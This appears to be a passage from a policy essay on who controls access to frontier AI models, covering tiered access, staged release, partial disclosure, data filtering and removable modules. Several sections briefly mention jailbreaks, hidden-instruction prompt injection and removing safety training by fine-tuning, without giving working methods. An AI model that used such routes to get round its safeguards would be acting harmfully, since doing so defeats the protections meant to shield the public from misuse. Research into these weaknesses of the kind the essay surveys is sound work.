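The developer has the clearest conflict of interest, because it sells access and an applicant may be a rival or a large customer. Companies close to the developer also have mixed interests. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud backer.

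The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Anthropic had sued. This doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate. But when officials give no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for security or out of hostility to the company. The Center gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because its job includes breaking into foreign systems and it has its own uses for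 the models it rates. An independent body would have the fewest conflicts if neither the industry nor a ministry controlled its budget.

### MAIAM: tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators rather than developers sort AI systems into three tiers and set the conditions of access to each. They note that most schemes for graded release describe choices a developer makes about its own product.

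Tier 1, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could use anonymously, with open weights where possible. Tier 2, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Some of its models could still be open-weight. Tier 3 would contain frontier models, whose weights nobody could publish. Only vetted organisations could use these models, and their use would be logged and their access could be revoked.

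A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four scores:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>usage/safety</sub>)

A mathematics tutor might score 1 for intended use, 1 for its field and 2 for capability. If it could also start other agents and acquire resources by itself, it would probably score 3 for autonomy, which would put the whole system in Tier 3. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

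Toh and Jain also set a ceiling on how widely a system may be available. The ceiling falls as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. They give no numbers, which leaves most of the power with the regulator, who decides how high the ceiling is.

They compare three ways of assigning tiers. Developers can assign them themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set thresholds by law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. The third option, which they prefer, is for an independent body to certify systems against published tests. They suggest national AI safety institutes for this role, with an international standards body to coordinate them.

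CAISI, the nearest US equivalent of such an institute, belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic. CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The researchers may well be independent-minded, but they work for one of the parties. An institute would need its own legal basis before it could overrule a minister.

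Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands" and hope that a broad Tier 2 will lessen this effect. They also accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. Someone who wants frontier weights could still be refused under their scheme, and the main change would be who makes that decision.

### When a tier is more than a favour

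Defenders of tiered access can reply that the objection depends on the words "at will". Few people think of a driving licence as a favour, even though the state can take it away. The rules are public, an official who revokes a licence must give a reason from a known list, and the driver can appeal to someone else. If access to a model worked like this, anyone who met the conditions would be entitled to it, and premise 2 would be false.

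Such a system would need published criteria, appeals and independent administration. At present only parts of it exist.

| | Published criteria | Appeals | Independent administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes | In part; OpenAI may refuse people who meet its conditions | Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion | No |
| US vetting of models | No; classified benchmark, unpublished framework | The executive order creates no enforceable right | No |
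| MAIAM | Proposed | No procedure for rejected applicants | Proposed |

There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and escape review. But officials could publish the rest of the framework, including who may apply, how long a decision takes and what grounds justify a refusal, without revealing the test questions. Secrecy about these rules also favours the companies included when the White House previewed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of that preview, and that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. On the day of the order, the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified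 benchmarks could turn a voluntary review into gatekeeping that favours incumbents.

Anthropic has begun drafting criteria for a related decision, how seriously to take a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposes to score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability if weaker models could do the same. Anthropic proposed these criteria after the dispute, so it is unsurprising that they support its side, but a public scale would at least have given both sides the same criteria to argue about.

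Appeals processes are the furthest from being in place. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This would protect developers better than users. If Anthropic overturns a restriction in court, its customers regain access to the model, but the ruling doesn't help a researcher whom Anthropic itself turned away.

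A perfect appeals system could make a company decide applications fairly, but it couldn't make the company keep a model in service unless the law went much further. It would address the concerns of people who fear arbitrary treatment, but do little for those who want to run a model without depending on anyone.

### Publication is one company's decision too

The public votes on neither gatekeeping nor the publication of weights, although supporters of open weights sometimes present publication as the democratic alternative. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it made a choice on behalf of every bank and hospital that someone might attack with the model, and none of them could refuse or appeal. Moonshot can't reverse that choice, whereas a gatekeeper can later admit an applicant it wrongly rejected. Governments don't necessarily check such a choice first either. The US vetting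 plan exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

After the release, Moonshot can no longer cut off a customer who criticises it or a country that its government dislikes, as a gatekeeper could. It exercised great power over everybody by releasing the model, but it now has little power over the people who hold it. Moonshot still decides what the next model will be like and whether to publish it. Solaiman noted that even when large companies open their systems, the people who shape development are those working in the company's interests.

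People who mostly fear being shut out will prefer that a company irreversibly release a model's weights, because a gatekeeper could revoke their access at any time. Those who are mostly worried about an attack will prefer a gatekeeper, because officials or a company can then correct a bad decision about who gets access.

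## Staged release

A developer can keep a model's weights private while it tests the model, then publish them if the tests go well. This appeals to people who dislike both hasty publication and endless refusal, and they often call it a middle way between open and closed. Whether they are right depends on whether "open" and "closed" describe a model's state at a given time or a developer's plan for it.

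### A new policy, but no new state

On any given day of a staged release, a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is either closed-weight or open-weight. Until the last step, anyone who wants the weights has to do without them, just as they would if the developer never planned to release them.

Staged release adds a third policy to publishing now and never publishing. A policy here is a plan for whether the weights will be public on each date, and it may depend on what the developer learns in the meantime. If there are only two dates, and published weights stay public, the weights can be public on both dates, on the second only, or on neither. With twelve monthly dates there are thirteen possibilities, one for each month in which the developer could first publish and one for never publishing. Publishing now and never publishing are only two of these. Letting the decision depend on test results adds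 more policies, including the one supporters of staging usually have in mind, which is to restrict the weights now and publish them later if the model passes the tests.

A developer can also publish a model later, so an argument against publishing it now doesn't establish that it should never be published, or vice versa. If a model is too useful to withhold forever, that is a reason to publish it eventually, but it gives little reason to publish it today. Similarly, if nobody has tested a model properly, that is a reason to test it, but a poor reason to withhold it permanently.

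Anyone can check whether a model's weights can be downloaded, but a plan to release them later is harder to verify. During the waiting period, a developer that intends to publish the weights looks the same from outside as one that never will, so the public can rely only on the developer's statements and track record.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, its training code and its data because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. The company instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

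The standard example of staged release began as plain withholding. In its February post, OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It did not mention stages or give a date for the full model, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance.

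| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside partners that OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. A centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

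By August, a Cornell experiment had found that 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. Detectors of GPT-2's text were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

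That gap matters because it greatly changes the share of a detector's flags that are false. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

OpenAI said in August that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. The company had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

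Before OpenAI's last stage, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. Because the two students had no previous experience with language models, they concluded that a great many other people could do the same. They also argued that defenders needed large models because these were the best available tool for spotting text from other large models.

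OpenAI published the full model in November. It cited the small rise in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason for going ahead, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By then others had published larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

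OpenAI's staged release has two weaknesses as a test case. First, OpenAI had said that bad findings could stop the release, but not how bad they would have to be. A developer that sets no threshold in advance can treat almost any mixture of results as permission to continue. Second, OpenAI compared the full model with the previous stage. That made sense in November because nobody could withdraw the 774-million-parameter version. But a developer that always compares a new release with its own last one can end up releasing a far more capable model through small steps, none of which looks dangerous.

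### A date or a condition

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers saw the February announcement as a bid for publicity and a threat to academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt.

EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI's delay had no natural end and that OpenAI hadn't set one. Under responsible disclosure in computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company that can fix it and publishes once the fix is ready. But no company can fix society's vulnerability to fake news. EFF also complained that a few journalists had used the full model while academics couldn't.

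EFF was right about the missing end date, but its argument that no finite delay would reduce the risk seems too strong. The nine months did produce modest results: a detector, a public collection of GPT-2's output for studying detection, and a standard contract for sharing models with researchers.

Hugh Zhang, then a researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) that OpenAI should publish its model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Zhang reasoned that deception is much less effective when everybody knows it is possible, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity is a better defence than secrecy. Zhang would accept a short delay for an unusually dangerous deceptive technology if the developer committed to a release date.

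The argument was a good one for GPT-2, whose dangers lay almost entirely in deception. It supports the opposite policy for a model that can help someone break into a power grid or make a virus, because knowing about such an attack doesn't make it harmless. Zhang accepted this and wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible.

Both critics wanted a release date, but people who fear misuse want the model to meet a condition first. With a fixed date, the model is released even if it fails a test, while a condition without a date lets the developer keep testing forever. A developer could do better by setting a date for deciding whether to release the model, saying beforehand which results would lead it to refuse, and explaining any refusal. OpenAI made a weak version of this commitment when it promised to report back after six months, which it did.

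### API first, weights later

Several developers now stage a model's release by selling access before they publish the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) displayed a public countdown, with 230 people signed up for news. Moonshot published the weights on the promised day, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

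Kimi K3 was therefore still closed-weight when Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted in defence of open models on 24 July. Some of the alarm in Washington that week was about weights that had been promised but not yet released. People were right to take the promise seriously, but their reaction shows how easily a plan to publish a model's weights is mistaken for their release.

Mistral took a little longer to release Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. It opened an API preview on 6 October and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities would test the model in between. Le Recul (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, noted that the announcement used the word "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed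 both weights and licence as "Coming soon". Mistral had published the weights by 29 October.

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral had also trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral presents the extra training as a response to users' feedback. It clearly benefited customers, but it complicates the safety case because the published model differed slightly from the one examined by testers in early October, and skill at defending software can overlap with skill at attacking it. A developer that improves a model between testing and release needs to repeat at least some of the tests.

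Other developers wait until a model has a successor. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a few days after announcing its stronger closed models, Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although version 1.3 was already out. Lambert also thinks this training lowered its score on a widely used capability index by only one point. Meta says the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the safeguards of a larger system, as any downloaded copy may.

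### Safety or sales

A delay can have commercial uses unrelated to danger. While Kimi K3's weights were private, nobody could host the model without Moonshot's cooperation. On 27 July, the day the weights became public, Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. Moonshot's eleven-day head start on those competitors was worth money. Meta's timing also made business sense, since the company had already surpassed the model it gave away.

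Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive, and a company may have several, so it is more useful to ask whether any result of the checks would have changed what happened next. OpenAI said in 2019 that some results would. Moonshot may well have tested Kimi K3 thoroughly, but a public countdown makes it awkward to announce a bad result. Mistral falls between them because it named outside testers, including governments, but announced the publication date before their three weeks began.

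Solaiman wrote that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A delay of eleven days is long enough to find a crude jailbreak, but probably too short to find out whether extremists can use a model to mass-produce propaganda.

Testers who can only send prompts and read answers through an API preview also can't try fine-tuning the model for misuse. Seger and colleagues want every assessment before a model's release to consider this risk. GPT-2's partners tested it on copies of the model, so the 2019 checks were better in that respect.

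Partners who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to report embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets the model at each stage, so that auditors needn't fear losing access. The board would also bring in people the developer might not think of. But the board would have no way to deal with a developer that ignores the auditors unless it could also postpone the release.

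Sometimes the promised weights don't arrive, and until they do, the model is closed-weight. Leahy, for example, announced that he would release his replication of GPT-2, then openly withdrew the plan for safety reasons. A chart of leading models that Mozilla dated 1 September 2026 has a category for "Weights promised, not shipped". The label covers both late releases and broken promises, and if the developer gave no date, nobody can say when a late release becomes a broken promise.

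A hospital that has to run a model offline can't use an API preview, but waiting eleven days for the weights does it little harm. The weights then give it the privacy, permanence and independence that tiered access couldn't. People who fear misuse get a chance to stop the release before the weights are published, but they have no control afterwards. How much that chance helps them depends on how good the checks are.

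### Two periods and a test

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is useful for two six-month periods. Public weights bring society a benefit of 10 per period, and restricted access brings 4. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing the weights causes a one-time harm of 120. The developer can publish now, never publish, or restrict access for one period while running a test that always correctly shows whether the model is dangerous.

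| Policy | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Never publish | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Restrict, test, publish if safe | 14 | 8 | 13.4 |

A developer that believed it had to publish now or never would find the two options exactly equal. Waiting is better than either by 5.4. The example assumes that the model doesn't leak and that no rival publishes a comparable one in the meantime.

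The table also helps explain why staged releases get so little credit. If the model turns out to be safe, publishing at once would have brought 20 instead of 14, and critics can say the delay was pointless. If it turns out to be dangerous, never publishing would have worked just as well. Waiting is never the single best choice in hindsight, yet it has the highest average. GPT-2 seems to have been fairly harmless, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to wait.

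Real tests miss things. Let *d* be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. The first period brings 4 whatever happens. In the second, a safe model brings 10, a dangerous model that the test catches stays restricted and brings 4, and a dangerous model that it misses brings 10 − 120 = −110. The average is

4 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [4*d* − 110(1 − *d*)] = 2 + 11.4*d*.

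Waiting is worth more than 8 only if *d*, the share of dangerous models the test catches, is greater than 6/11.4, or about 0.53. Waiting is worth 11.1 if the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but 6.6 if it catches 40%, which is less than either publishing now or never publishing.

That last figure assumes that the developer publishes whenever the model passes. But when *d* is 0.4, a model that passes still has a 6.25% chance of being dangerous, and with these numbers publishing in the second period is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5%. The developer should then keep the model restricted, which brings the average back to 8. The chance falls to 5% when *d* reaches 0.53, and above that threshold it is worthwhile to publish a model that passes.

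False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test wrongly flags a share *f* of safe models, the average falls by 5.4*f*, because each wrongly flagged model stays restricted and loses 6. With *f* at 20%, waiting is better only if the test catches more than about 62% of dangerous models.

Much of the disagreement about staging is probably about the 10% chance of danger. Someone who puts that chance at 2% should publish now, for an average of 17.6, since testing first would average only 13.9 even with a perfect test. The two policies are equal at a chance of about 5.3%. People can therefore agree about the value of testing in general and still disagree about a particular model. The loss from delay also matters. If restricted access brought 8 per period instead of 4, a safe model would lose only 2 by waiting, so generous tiered access makes a staged release easier to justify.

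### The value of an open choice

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. A planner who waits can still build later, but can't restore the land after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who compares the expected benefits without allowing for what might be learned later will be too ready to build. This is true even of a planner who is indifferent to risk, because waiting gives the planner a chance to learn more and act on it.

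They called the missing item quasi-option value. In the example above, it is the difference of 5.4 between 13.4 and 8, and only the reversible choice has it.

The value disappears if the developer won't act on what it learns. Restricting the model for one period and then publishing it regardless averages 2, the worst result of any policy considered here. A delay purely for sales has the same effect on society, however profitable it is for the company. A delay may still reduce the harm from a dangerous model if defenders use the time to repair software or otherwise prepare. With these numbers, a fixed delay without any test beats both publishing now and never publishing only if it cuts the harm from 120 to below 60.

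Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on being able to get the information without taking the irreversible step. Testers can learn a good deal about a model in private, but some facts, such as what criminals actually try to do with it, emerge only when millions of people have it. Developers can learn some of these facts at lower risk by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did. But people may not bother to misuse a weak model. OpenAI itself thought that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, so a few months with little misuse after a small release are poor evidence about a much more capable model.

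## Publishing some components, or a weaker version

A developer can also publish part of what it has made and keep the rest private. People use the term "partial disclosure" for two largely unrelated practices. A developer can tell outsiders more about a model by publishing material such as its training data, code and test results, whether or not it releases the weights. It can also keep its best model private and let outsiders have a weaker or altered one by publishing that model's weights.

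### Training data, code and test results

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with its own parts. The datasets, for instance, include the text for the main training run, the examples for fine-tuning and the questions for testing. Documentation, licences and safeguards can accompany any component, and a developer can be more open with one component than another.

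Training data shows that this is separate from the decision about weights, because real models fill all four combinations.

| | Detailed account of the training data | Little about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The Swiss national model | gpt-oss, from OpenAI |
| Closed-weight | GPT-3, from OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic |

A public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code together, according to Mozilla. Anyone may download gpt-oss, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the trillions of tokens of training text in only a few lines, as mostly about science, coding and general knowledge and filtered for harmful content. OpenAI has never published GPT-3's weights, but its 2020 paper on the model listed the collections of text used in training and how much each contributed. For Claude Opus 4, the public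 has neither the weights nor such a list. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic among several developers that mention filtering harmful text out of their training data without giving precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

Closed-weight models can still be well documented. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only to selected partners, which made the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid ones, as Fortune (2026) observed. Yet Meta published a safety report on the model, in which it reported low rates of deception but admitted that Muse Spark was susceptible to jailbreaks that adapt to its defences and to instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads.

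Developers of open-weight models usually disclose little about their training data. None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's survey met the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI. The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this finding come from OSI's older definition for software, which doesn't cover training data. The Swiss consortium's release suggests that the obstacle isn't technical. A company may fear lawsuits over the text it used or want to stop rivals from copying its recipe, and a publicly funded project has less reason to worry about either.

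### Why documentation is not a midpoint

Basdevant and colleagues note that some earlier schemes score a model's openness, for example as seven out of ten. Suppose a model gets one point each for public data, code and weights. A model with public data and code scores two, and a model with only public weights scores one, even though only the second can be downloaded. Publishing data, code or documentation doesn't make a closed-weight model partly open-weight.

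Publishing a complete recipe without the weights would let others train an equivalent model, but only if they could pay for the training. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. On a thousand of these chips, that would take almost three months, and at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour it would cost $4.2 million, excluding failed attempts. A frontier model can cost a hundred times as much. Publishing only the recipe would therefore help governments and large companies far more than it would help a doctoral student. Few supporters of open weights want that, and it would hardly reassure people who fear hostile states.

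Disclosure does at least partly meet two other demands, one of which is scrutiny. If the developer releases the training data, outsiders can check without the weights whether it includes test questions, whose writing it includes, and whether the developer left dangerous material in. A developer's own test results are weaker evidence, because the developer chose the tests and outsiders need at least an API to repeat them.

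The other demand is reproducibility, for which the weights are neither necessary nor sufficient. A scientist who wants to repeat the training and compare the results needs the data and the code, and can't recover them from the weights. But documentation doesn't help people who want to run a model privately, retrain it or keep it permanently.

Even people who believe in disclosure sometimes withhold something. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and training data, but not the text that their filter had removed. Having all of that text in one place would have been convenient for an attacker.

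### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On 12 October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them "our most capable models". Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, but only subscribers to the coding product can use Muse Wonder Full. On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model.

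Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Muse Spark Open is the strongest open-weight model from an American company, but Lambert ranks it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released in the summer. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms Lambert's view that Muse Spark Open is a form of Muse Spark 1.2.

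*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the day Muse Wonder launched, Meta had not said whether it would release the model's weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has since said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts this with a recent remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

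A weaker model can still give its users most of what they want from open weights. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, taking up 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The largest open-weight models need a room full of expensive chips, so a hospital that wants to keep its patients' data on site may get more use out of the weaker model. Muse Spark Open also ranks somewhat above GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, expects Muse Spark Open to be good enough for many of the customers Meta would need for its paid model, Muse Wonder.

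Meta's licence limits users' independence. According to Lambert, it requires products to display the words "Built with Muse", imposes an acceptable use policy, and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate licence. These terms also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it.

People who fear misuse have to ask whether Muse Spark Open is weak enough to release safely. Meta gave it additional safety training, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it met the thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it would be too late to stop the release. Safety training of this kind also tends to be easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, found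 that people could consistently remove existing protections through further training, with a few hundred small adjustments to the weights or fewer. The risk therefore depends largely on what the model could do without its safeguards.

### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The two models have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and a permissive licence. The larger one fits on a single H100 chip, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has. The larger model performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models of the time. On a test of conversations about health, it did nearly as well as o3, a much stronger model.

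Developers had usually tested open-weight models only as released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this is inadequate because a determined attacker will modify the model. They imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained copies of gpt-oss, which they did not release, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

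Wallace and colleagues compared the results with two standards. The absolute standard was OpenAI's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered copies performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level. The relative standard was the performance of open-weight models that attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what attackers already had. The researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

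The relative standard is easier to abuse than the absolute one, because small steps can add up across developers just as they can in one company's staged release. An absolute limit prevents this if the developer keeps to it and the tests are good. But these tests can't prove that a model is safe, because somebody may later find a better way to bring out its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks, which show only the minimum that an attacker could achieve.

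When OpenAI published the weights of a model that it judged to be below its "High" threshold in biology, it was already selling a more capable product, ChatGPT Agent. It had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" as a precaution, because it might have met the threshold, and did not publish its weights.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

A developer can also try to make a model that is weaker only in dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the simplest method, removing dangerous material from the text before training begins.

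The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program checked every document against a list of terms connected with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept about half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

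To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. They first had to clean up the test, because someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. On a version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge appeared intact.

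More importantly for publication, the filtered models' protection withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier protections had. Retraining on encyclopedia articles, which a user might do with no harmful intent, quickly weakened the other protections but left that of the filtered models unchanged.

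This is impressive, but 300 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. The harmless stand-in texts and questions used in the study cost their makers more than $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that somebody supplies in a document. None of the defences the researchers tried, alone or together, withstood their strongest combined attack. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The models tested were also tiny by current standards and had no training as assistants.

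Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss had about half as much biological training data as o4-mini, yet did about as well on biology. This is little evidence against filtering out nearly all of a subject, because a model may still learn the subject from half the data.

Later work suggests that developers can go further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in, both filtering it out and actively suppressing it during training. Their billion-weight model needed over twenty times as much retraining as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. That is a large gain, though the model was about three thousand times smaller than the largest open-weight ones.

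### Removable modules

A developer that filters training data must choose what to leave out before training, so a company that wants one version with virology and another without has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by the company AE Studio and researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to avoid this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned the work in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

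They add small extra modules to each layer of the network, one for every sensitive subject. In their main experiment there were four: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. For an input *x*, such a layer computes

output = *C*(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*),

where *C* is the shared core, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time. General text trains the core. Much of the specialist knowledge thus collects in the module, and most of it goes when the developer takes the module out.

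Four modules allow sixteen combinations from a single training run. The researchers compared five of these with five separately filtered models and got similar results for a fifth of the training cost. They also tested what happens when half of the training text carries no label to show its subject, as is likely with text from the internet. They scored each model by how far through its training an ordinary model would have been when it did equally well on the unwanted subjects. Filtering left the model at 85%, because the unlabelled documents slipped through, while removing modules left it at 60%. (A model gets part of the way on any subject just by learning to read, so nobody should expect zero.)

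A developer could publish the weights of the core and let vetted users work with the complete model on the developer's computers. Roland and colleagues suggest something like this. Publishing the core would give the public nearly all of a frontier model, whereas Meta and OpenAI gave away models that were weaker overall.

This is still a proposal. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models have about 600 times as many. The separation between subjects became clearer as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the researchers ran the largest sizes only once and don't know how later stages of training would affect the separation. They tested whether a small amount of retraining could restore a removed ability, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover part of it.

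Their most basic worry is that some dangerous abilities can't be separated from useful ones at all. Virology may be distinct enough from the rest of biology to remove. Cybersecurity looks much harder to separate, because a model that can write and repair programs has much of the skill needed to break them.

### Is the frontier model still closed?

Publishing a second model doesn't change the status of the first. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, for example, doesn't let the public download Muse Wonder. Similarly, if a developer removes some modules from a model and publishes the rest, the reduced version is open-weight but the complete version remains closed-weight. If Meta published Muse Wonder itself next year, that would be a staged release.

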